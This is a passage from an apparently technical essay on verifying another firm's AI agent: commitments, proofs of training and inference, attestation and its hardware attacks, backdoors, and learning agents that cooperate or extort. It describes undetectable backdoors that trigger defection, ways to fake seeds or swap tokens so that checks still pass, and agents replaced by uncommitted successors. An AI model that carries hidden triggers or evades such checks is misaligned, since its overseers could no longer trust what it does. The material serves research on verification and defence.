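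With a simple hash, A needs every weight to check the fingerprint. A Merkle tree lets A check one weight without the others. B hashes each weight separately, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, level by level, until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To show that a weight is included in the root, B reveals that weight and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. For a model with 405 billion weights, B reveals 39 fingerprints, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

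B can commit to its training plan in the same way. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that a trainer publish the following value before training begins:

H( H(architecture) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ denotes concatenation. The trainer can later prove that a batch of data belonged to the agreed dataset without revealing the rest of the dataset.

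A commitment to weights fixes a list of numbers, but it doesn't show how B obtained them, whether B's agent uses them, or how a network with those weights behaves. B could also publish commitments to several models and choose among them later, unless the firms agree beforehand which one counts. Comparing fingerprints also can't show that two networks are nearly identical, because networks that differ only by a rounding error have unrelated fingerprints.

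Hashing is fast enough to do often. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its optimiser's running averages in about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip.

### Rerunning parts of the training

The most direct way to check the third claim is to repeat the training. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a version that requires less computation, called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the intervals from the saved weights and compares the results with the next checkpoints. Arun and colleagues describe the verifier as picking the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training tends to change them in small steps.

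A trainer that knows this rule has a reason to keep its false steps small. Arun and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks, citing *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which the seven people who proposed the method wrote with one other author. A related technique tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the trainer claims to have just used. Arun and colleagues consider both techniques narrow, say they lack rigorous guarantees, and suggest they may suit only low-value tasks.

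Picking intervals at random works better against extensive cheating than against a small change. If B falsifies a share f of the intervals and A reruns k of them, A finds at least one false interval with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose there are 10,000 intervals and A reruns 100. If B falsified 5% of them, A has a 99.4% chance of finding out. If B falsified only one, the chance is 1%, and one interval may be enough to teach an agent a rare behaviour, such as defecting when the stakes are very high.

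### Why two honest runs can differ

A rerun may also fail to match even if B was honest. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. They round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the next addition also gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

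A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different GPU models split them differently, and even on one device the order of addition can depend on how the data sit in memory. The order can change the result slightly, and training carries these differences into every later step. When a language model gives two words almost equal probability, a tiny difference may also change which word it chooses, and therefore the text that follows.

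A verifier can respond by allowing a margin of error. *TOPLOC* does this for inference, the computation that turns a model's input into its output. It stores a compressed record of the network's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A verifier with its own copy of the model then checks whether the recorded values are close enough to the ones it computes. In tests across several types of GPU, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But changes small enough to fall within the margin would go undetected, and A would need B's weights to run the check.

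The alternative is to make honest runs agree exactly. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in a fixed order on any GPU that follows the same arithmetic standard. RepOps takes longer to run than ordinary software.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
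| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

RepOps works only on a single GPU and in 32-bit precision, but developers usually train large models on many GPUs in lower precision. An earlier method by Srivastava and colleagues computes in higher precision and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. Arun and colleagues report that training with this method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, but requires storing 18 megabytes of decisions per training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

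Repeatability adds much less overhead if both runs use identical hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. It is harder to keep the overhead low when a model is so large that several GPUs share the work of a single layer. The existing repeatable settings for that arrangement reduce communication speed between GPUs by 64% to 89%.

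### Finding the first disagreement

Once honest runs agree exactly, two parties can settle a dispute about a long computation by checking a tiny part of it. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. At least two providers carry out the same training and report a hash of the result. If the hashes differ, a referee looks for the first step at which the providers disagreed. For example, if the training has 8,000 steps and each provider saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, comparing the checkpoints narrows the search to 400 steps.

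1. Both providers send the hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The providers rerun those 400 steps and save 20 new checkpoints. This narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one.
3. The providers rerun that step and send hashes of every operation in it, including the inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
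4. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed design of the network. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to an earlier hash that both accepted. If they agree on both but report different outputs, the referee carries out the operation itself.

Each provider reruns 421 steps, or about 5% of training. Using 100 checkpoints at each level reduces this to about 1%, but increases storage for an 8-billion-parameter model from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The same procedure works for inference, so it can also check the agent's current actions.

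In Arun and colleagues' version, the referee always accepts the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, no dispute arises. The main drawback is that two providers do the work one could do. With the overhead of RepOps, this takes about 3.3 times the usual computing time for training the 1-billion-parameter model on an A100, and about 4.5 times for fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter one.

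Firm A could act as the second provider. It would not have to trust anyone else, but it would end up with a complete copy of B's agent and training data. If B won't accept this, the firms need an outside company that B trusts with its secrets and A trusts not to collude with B. Neither provider can rerun the market, so both would have to take the recorded encounters as given and repeat only the learning.

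### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets B show that it carried out a computation correctly without handing over its weights or data. B rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. The verifier then tests the equations at random.

For example, suppose B claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, X and W, gives a third table Y, and that each has 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing Y takes about 69 billion multiplications. Instead, the verifier can pick a random list r of 4,096 numbers and check whether

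X(Wr) = Yr

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If any entry of Y is wrong, the check almost certainly fails, because B committed to Y before it learned r. Practical systems use more complex tests in which the verifier doesn't see the tables. They often get the random numbers by hashing what B has already committed to, so B can produce the whole proof without exchanging messages.

The equations use arithmetic modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach it. A false result could therefore look correct if a number had wrapped around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers make the prover faster. Some sums inside a language model can exceed a billion, so Solberg had to prove limits on the size of the numbers at every step.

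### Proving that committed weights chose the action

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. Two systems published in late 2026, Solberg's and FlashProve, reduced this to less than 100 times for inference, on much larger models than before. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check which model answered them. FlashProve could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

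| | FlashProve | Solberg's system |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time compared with ordinary inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random choices | No | Yes |

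The two overhead figures use different baselines. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the range for FlashProve, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a similar one of 71 to 93 times. Both ranges compare proving time with the time an efficient server takes to read the same text. Solberg compares proving time with the time the same system takes to compute the answer. At public GPU prices, Solberg's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so an agent that made 1,000 decisions of that size a day would cost its owner $64 a day in proofs.

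Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, which is a problem for a firm that wants to keep its model secret. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model, and the agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would produce that many in 19 days. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

The check on random choices matters for agents with mixed policies. Suppose B's committed policy cooperates 90% of the time, and B picks the random seed that determines its action. If B tries 20 seeds, it has an 88% chance of finding one that leads to defection, and it can then produce a valid proof for that seed. The seed must therefore come from a source that B doesn't control, such as a shared random device. Solberg's system derives it from a number that the client supplies. In its default setting, FlashProve proves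 only which next token the model gives the highest probability, so it suits agents that always take their most probable action.

Both systems avoid floating-point trouble by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which is a slightly different agent. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the most likely next token from the whole-number version of one 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two other models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song objects that the proof is then about a model that the provider doesn't run. The provider can fix this by running the whole-number version, and Solberg's software for doing so was about as fast as a standard 8-bit version when it served one user. Firms that write a contract from scratch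 could name the whole-number version as the agent.

### Checking only a sample

Song's own system leaves the model in floating-point form. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, a random draw selects parts of it, and the provider proves that each selected part is correct to within normal rounding. With the default settings, each of three groups of checks samples 105 items. If half the items were bad, the probability that all 105 checks would miss them is 2^−105, so a provider that tried 2^64 times would still almost certainly fail.

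The guarantee doesn't cover changes to less than half the tokens. Song states that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. The system targets providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, which would change nearly all of the output, and doesn't aim to prevent small changes. But a partner that wants to defect needs only a small change. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then one token for its choice to cooperate or defect, B can replace the last token and alter only 0.2% of the response. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work and still allow this change.

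Sampling makes proofs much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 388 seconds. A sampled check of values along a path through the network took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the values and 12.4 milliseconds to verify. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly selected layers and reports a single completed run on a 70-billion-parameter model, though Song notes that the prototype doesn't keep the weights secret. Song's system took about 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

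### Proving the training itself

A proof of training covers the first three claims together. In ZKAudit, for example, the trainer commits to its dataset and final weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for further facts about either, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. But the proof has to cover the calculation of each weight's change as well as the network's output, and the trainer must repeat this for every training step.

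| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One step of training | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One step of training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At these speeds, one machine proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take 102 days with Kaizen and 29 days with VeriLoRA. VeriLoRA can handle a much larger model because it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA fine-tuning, depending on the number of added weights. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check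 the combined proof in about a fifth of a second.

Fine-tuning is probably the more relevant case for learning agents, because a firm is more likely to update an existing model during deployment than to train one from scratch. If B's agent makes one small update a day, proving time is no obstacle. But these systems were built for datasets that exist before training starts. A learning agent's data arrive as it plays, so the firms would have to commit to the record of each encounter before B proved the update.

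*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a trained model performs instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test material, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on it. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't adapt the weights to the test. The 131 seconds given for the largest model is the sum of separately measured operations, not the time for one complete proof. Firm A could use this method to learn how B's agent responds to situations A chooses, including high-stakes ones, but even verified weights don't reveal how the agent will act in untested situations.

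For the largest models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining commitments with sampling. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate values at every training step. An auditor would later select some steps, and the trainer would rerun them and prove that the results fit the hashes. Since a trainer might invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place, the auditor's devices would also record the traffic between the trainer's machines.

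They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs. Storing the weights from 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. Nobody has built the system, and its designers expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, which most of the agents in the experiments on learning games use to acquire their policies.

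### Statements signed by a processor

Remote attestation relies on hardware instead of reruns or proofs. The maker of a secure processor gives each chip secret keys that should never leave it, and the chip encrypts the memory in which a protected program runs.

1. B loads the agreed program, and the processor hashes it.
2. A sends a fresh random number, so that B can't reuse an old statement.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's hash and A's number.
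4. A checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

The statement covers only the first of the four claims. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, points out that it shows which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. The firms can extend it to the other claims by agreeing on a program that hashes its own data and signs both the weights it produces and each action it takes using them. The program runs directly on the chip, so B does not have to compute a lengthy proof, and only the hardware limits the size of the model.

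In return, A has to trust the maker's manufacturing, key management and internal software. It also has to trust whoever has physical control of the machine, as attacks in 2025 showed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that one attack, TEE.fail, extracted the key that certifies attestations from Intel's TDX technology and defeated one of the protections in AMD's SEV-SNP. B could use such a key to sign a convincing but false statement that it is running a particular program. A second attack, Battering RAM, also extracted secrets from protected memory. A third, WireTap, broke the server version of Intel's older SGX technology (cited in *Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

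*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can't fix without changing the hardware. Both require physical access, so machines in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack.

The makers had largely excluded such attacks from their promises. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's white paper on its H100 GPU lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. SEV-SNP's security model likewise relies on the host not to tamper with the chip, though AMD has introduced defences against some attacks on memory. This exclusion makes sense for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company, but less so for A, because the machine may stand in B's building and B might gain by cheating. The firms could reduce the problem by running both agents in a data centre that neither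 controls.

Physical security isn't always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan processors. A would therefore also have to decide which chip generations to accept, and revise the list as researchers find new weaknesses.

The methods compare as follows. Costs are multiples of the ordinary computation unless the table gives a time.

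| Method | What it certifies | What A must trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning logged checkpoints | Code and data produced the weights, in the intervals checked | That the check includes any false interval | A share of the training, plus storage | Image classifiers in 2021, before the later attacks |
| Refereed delegation | All four claims, for agreed code and recorded data | At least one honest provider | About 3.3 to 4.5 times for training | Repeatable fine-tuning at 8 billion parameters |
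| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Code and data produced the weights | The cryptography | 17 to 250 seconds per fine-tuning step | One fine-tuning step at 13 billion parameters |
| Full proof of inference | The weights produced the action | The cryptography | 41 to 95 times | 400.7 billion parameters |
| Sampled proof of inference | Most of the computation followed the weights | The cryptography, and that small deviations do no harm | Milliseconds to minutes per response | One run at 70 billion parameters |
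| Remote attestation | The machine loaded the agreed code, which can sign the rest | The chip's maker and whoever has physical control | No separate proof | Commercial server processors and GPUs |

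## What verification of an algorithm leaves unknown

Suppose firm A has valid proof that firm B's agent runs the agreed code with the agreed weights. A still has to work out what that agent will do, what B might do by means other than the agent, and how far it can rely on the check.

### From code to behaviour

No general method can read any program and determine how it will behave. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out such a method for every yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Suppose a checker could determine, for any agent, whether it will ever defect. Take any program P and build an agent that runs one more step of P each round, cooperates while P is still running and defects once P finishes. The checker could then determine whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

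The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes gives no answer. DUPOC, the proof-searching program described earlier, works this way and defects whenever it finds no proof that its partner will cooperate. The firms could also agree to use only programs that are easy to check.

The theorem does not apply to a network with fixed weights and a limited input length, because A could in principle run it on every input. But if the agent reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible inputs. If the agent keeps learning, A would also have to try every possible history.

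A could instead try to understand how the network works internally. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay for the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä doubts that this would be enough. Leskelä thinks advanced AI systems may be as opaque as brains, and that someone who can interpret an agent's decisions can't necessarily predict them in a particular negotiation. One of the essay's examples is a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped the connections between these neurons but still don't understand most of how its nervous system works.

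The comparison probably understates what A could do. The worm's map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas A would have every weight if B disclosed them. A could then simulate the agent, but only in situations that A thought to try.

### Planted behaviour

B may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change a network's output. B would then know of inputs that A would never think to try. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

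The first construction works on any model but hides the backdoor only from someone who can't see the weights. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. B adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature, which could be hidden in the last digits of a price, for instance. If the signature is there, the agent defects. Without the key, A can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered network's output differs from the original's.

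In the second construction, B runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. No efficient test of the weights and training data can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if B also reveals those numbers. The proof covers two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve.

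A proof of training would therefore fail to detect this backdoor if B had chosen the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, that the trainer could prove it had drawn them properly, or that several servers could generate them by a coin-tossing protocol. A shared random device could also supply the numbers here. These remedies assume that the firms have agreed on the training algorithm. If B also supplies the expertise and designs the algorithm, the problem is considerably harder.

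In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gave its owner no real advantage, because others could efficiently produce equally strong manipulations without the key. They constructed a much stronger backdoor for deep networks that meet two conditions. The first layer must multiply the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a fixed random table that compresses it to m numbers. The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs.

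B arranges the table so that the first layer maps a secret list of numbers, z, to nearly zero. Adding z to any input therefore changes the input substantially but barely changes the output. If the layer compresses n numbers to m, the probability distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 0.1 for a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100. More computing power doesn't help a detector, because honest networks contain such lists too. But B knows one, and finding another is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

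This backdoor disguises one input as another but doesn't let B choose the output freely. It also needs a frozen random first layer, which ordinary language models lack. Another construction, from 2024, covers some language models. It relies on a form of obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the construction far from practical because this obfuscation takes an extremely large amount of computation.

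The results are more reassuring if B can influence the network only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure which installs a secret rule from labelled examples is itself a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover the rules that the attacker could install. When a secret key made the rule too hard to learn, the attacker failed to install it and the defender failed to recover it.

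Firm A would struggle to get the examples it needs. If B's agent defects only on a signal that B has never sent, A has seen no inputs that trigger defection and can't reconstruct the rule until B has used it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers a different defender, who must recognise a randomly chosen trigger. When computation is limited, recognising the trigger can be easier than learning the whole function, but it is impossible if the class of functions is rich enough to allow obfuscation.

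A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Taking the most common result of 101 attempts reduces the error rate to about 1%, even if the program always gets the original sum wrong.

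This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The proofs for machine learning likewise require the correct answers to follow certain patterns, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. Nobody has shown that good decisions in a negotiation have such a structure.

### Whether one verified network is enough

Even if B's agent has no backdoor, B can still break the bargain in other ways. The certified agent might honour the warehouse agreement while another of B's agents uses A's shipping data to win over A's customers. B might replace the certified agent just before a large contract. An agent that can write software might build a successor that has made no commitments.

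Leskelä raises a related objection about agents that redesign themselves to be transparent. Others could inspect the redesigned agent, but it would take a lot of effort to make sure that it hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings before the redesign. Appointing a delegate whose goals make a promise credible doesn't solve the problem, because the principal must first prove that it will stick with the delegate. Leskelä suggests training an agent openly for a single negotiation, but someone with broader abilities would probably still have to carry out the deal.

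The opposing view is that verifying one network can be enough if its principal has committed to using it. The firms could put their agreement in a blockchain program that accepts only moves signed by the certified agents, so a substitute or successor would have no valid moves. This seems sound for payments, bids and access to a network, where the program can reject anything unsigned. But it doesn't stop B from misusing A's data elsewhere, so this arrangement is enough only if every action that could harm A has to pass through the program.

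The two sides also disagree about whether hiding intentions is easier than detecting them. Leskelä expects that differences in ability will leave room for deception. The optimistic reply is that an advanced AI may find it easier to examine another network, perhaps without knowing much about its training, than to conceal its own plans. The work on backdoors counts against this reply when B controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. It applies much less to a network that B trained under verification with random numbers it couldn't choose. Evidence about training therefore seems more important than the optimistic reply implies.

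Difficult verification might at least discourage threats. Leskelä points out that a partner who wants a deal will help to check a commitment, while the target of a threat may refuse to examine it. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since they need little checking and suit threats better than they suit complicated trades.

### Slightly unreliable observation

A commitment influences other players only through what they observe or expect. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that even slight errors in observation can destroy a commitment's value. In the following payoffs, from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), a leader commits to an output, and a follower observes it before choosing its own. The leader's payoff is listed first.

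| | Follower: small output | Follower: moderate output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: moderate output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader commits to a large output. The follower then prefers a small one, and the leader gets 4.80. If they chose at the same time, both would choose moderate outputs and the leader would get 3.20.

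Suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to choose a large output in equilibrium, the follower would dismiss any report of a moderate one as an error and choose a small output regardless. But the leader could then switch to a moderate output without changing the follower's response, and get 6.40. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore for both to choose moderate outputs, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

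Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses a large output 99% of the time. When the follower sees a moderate output, the signal is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower has reason to consider it and responds with a small output about 49% of the time. The leader averages 4.78, which preserves nearly all the benefit of commitment. With 10% errors it still averages 4.60.

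Huck and Müller's experiment supports this reply. At each error rate, 20 leaders played the game for five rounds with changing partners. At the 1% rate, the number of leaders choosing a large output rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. At the 10% rate, it rose from 7 to 14.

A cost of checking creates a similar problem, because a follower who is already certain of the leader's action has no reason to check it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost makes a commitment as useless as an unobservable one, although it regains its value if players are not fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain both results by the follower's certainty. In practice, a follower is rarely sure of the leader's aims, beliefs or rationality, so it has a reason to check, and the leader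 has a reason to influence what the follower sees.

This explanation makes Bagwell's result less worrying for firms that don't fully trust each other, but it doesn't apply in every setting. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that mixed equilibria don't restore the benefit when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Oechssler and Schlag tried various models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example, and nearly all led to the outcome without commitment. People in the laboratory learned the opposite, so it is unclear what learning agents would do.

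The problem disappears if the follower has bound itself to act on the signal, because it then can't dismiss an unwelcome report as an error. The follower in Bagwell's game has no reason to bind itself, since it does better when the leader can't commit, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma both firms can gain by binding themselves.

### How accurate a check must be

Suppose the firms play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A commits its agent to cooperate unless a check indicates that B's agent will defect, in which case A's agent defects too. A needs this commitment because its agent would otherwise gain by defecting even when the check indicates no defection.

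Let p be the probability that the check catches a defector. If B's agent defects, it gets 0 when the check misses it and −2 when the check catches it, so its average payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−2) = −2p

Cooperating gives B −1 if the check never makes false accusations, so B does better by cooperating only if p is greater than 1/2. The relevant p is the one for the cheat B would choose. A check might catch 99% of careless substitutions but only 10% of those designed to evade it. B would then average −0.2 with an evasive substitution, which is much better than −1.

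Now suppose the check also accuses an honest cooperator with probability f. A's agent then defects against it and B gets −3. Cooperating gives B an average of

(1 − f) × (−1) + f × (−3) = −1 − 2f

This is better than −2p only if p − f is greater than 1/2. A stricter check can therefore undermine cooperation even though it catches more cheats, as these invented examples show.

| Check | Catches a defector | Accuses a cooperator | B's payoff from cooperating | B's payoff from defecting |
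|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | −1.04 | −1.20 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | −1.20 | −1.60 |
| Strict | 90% | 45% | −1.90 | −1.80 |

If both agents check each other and their errors are independent, B sometimes gains from a false alarm about A. Each then averages −1 − f when both follow the rule, and B does better by following it if p is greater than (1 + f)/2.

A deposit lowers the accuracy that the firms need. Return to the case where only A's agent checks, and suppose B loses a deposit of L points whenever the check accuses it. Cooperation then pays if

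p − f > 1/(2 + L)

With a deposit of 8, the difference between p and f only has to exceed 10 percentage points. A check that flagged 20% of defectors and 5% of cooperators would be enough, since B would get −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

The deposit also increases the loss from a false alarm. B would get −2 without an agreement, so it gains by signing and cooperating only if f is below 1/(2 + L), or 10% in this case. If a planted trigger reduced p to 0.1%, the deposit would have to exceed 998 points even with no false alarms, and if the check never caught the cheating, no deposit would deter it. With a deposit above 998 points, the firms could tolerate only a false alarm rate of less than one in a thousand.

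## Experiments on cooperation with and without agreed infrastructure

In several experiments, selfish learners cooperated without a contract, a shared coin or a way to inspect each other's code. This is evidence against the claim that separately built agents need agreed infrastructure to cooperate, but its strength depends on what the learners already had in common.

### Learners that extort each other into cooperating

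Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. They added 2 to each of the usual payoffs, so mutual cooperation gave each player 1 per round and mutual defection gave 0. Each network received the whole record of the current game as input, so it could adapt to its partner during play without changing its weights, which is known as in-context learning. Between games, reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to raise the network's own payoff.

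Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed agents. A fixed agent is defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learner had to work out which kind of partner it faced from the partner's moves alone. With this mixture, the learners came to cooperate with each other under both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried.

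Weis and colleagues also reproduced the process one step at a time.

1. They trained learners against fixed agents only. These learners found out during a game what kind of partner they had and switched to the best reply.
2. They froze the weights of one such learner and trained a new one against it. The new learner discovered extortion, as M-FOS had, and took the larger share of the gains.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

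The learners ended up in mutual defection when they trained only against each other, without the fixed agents. They also did so when they trained on the full mixture but received a label at the start of each game that identified the partner as a learner or gave the fixed agent's five numbers. With the label, a learner presumably had no reason to adapt during games against other learners, so neither could push the other towards cooperation. The label is a crude form of verification, and it prevented cooperation here, but it revealed only that the partner was a learner and didn't bind the partner to anything.

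The learners had the same network design, training method and mixture of partners, and they trained against one another. They met for 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider long enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end. Two firms could arrive at similar conditions without a contract, especially if both start from large language models, which already learn in context and are trained on varied behaviour. But unless the firms exchanged information, this would happen only by luck.

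The cooperation may not be a learning equilibrium either. Under one training method, the extortioner in step 2 averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. A principal who can train against a partner's frozen agent may therefore prefer to exploit it. The victim in that test had met only fixed agents, so the finished cooperators might resist exploitation better. Under the same training method, some pairs in step 3 cooperated at first and later went back to defecting.

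### Q-learners that cooperate by accident

Much simpler learners can cooperate without any ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two players who each have $2 and may invest it in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. When only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Investing is the cooperative choice, but each player always does better by keeping the money.

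The players were Q-learners. They chose the action with the higher estimated value, except in a fraction ε of rounds, when they picked at random. Although they had no memory of earlier moves, for high values of g they cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles.

While both agents cooperate, one that occasionally tries defecting gets $3.80 when it does, so its estimate for defection rises until it switches. The other agent soon switches too, and both now get $2. Each agent now defects in nearly every round, so its estimate for defection falls quickly. It seldom cooperates, so its estimate for cooperation hardly changes and still reflects the time when its partner was cooperating. Both agents therefore return to cooperation at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

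For agents that start with identical estimates, they showed that lasting cooperation is possible only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The limit is about 0.67 when g is 1.8, but only 0.095 when g is 1.1. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula implies that agents that settle into the cooperative pattern prefer cooperation about 99% of the time. The result comes from a continuous-time approximation, which closely matched the simulations.

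Cooperation disappears if the algorithm updates both estimates at the same speed, for instance because it also learns the payoff the other action would have given. Better information makes the agents defect, as with the labels in Weis and colleagues' experiment. The coupling therefore depends on both principals choosing an algorithm with the same flaw of updating the two estimates at different speeds.

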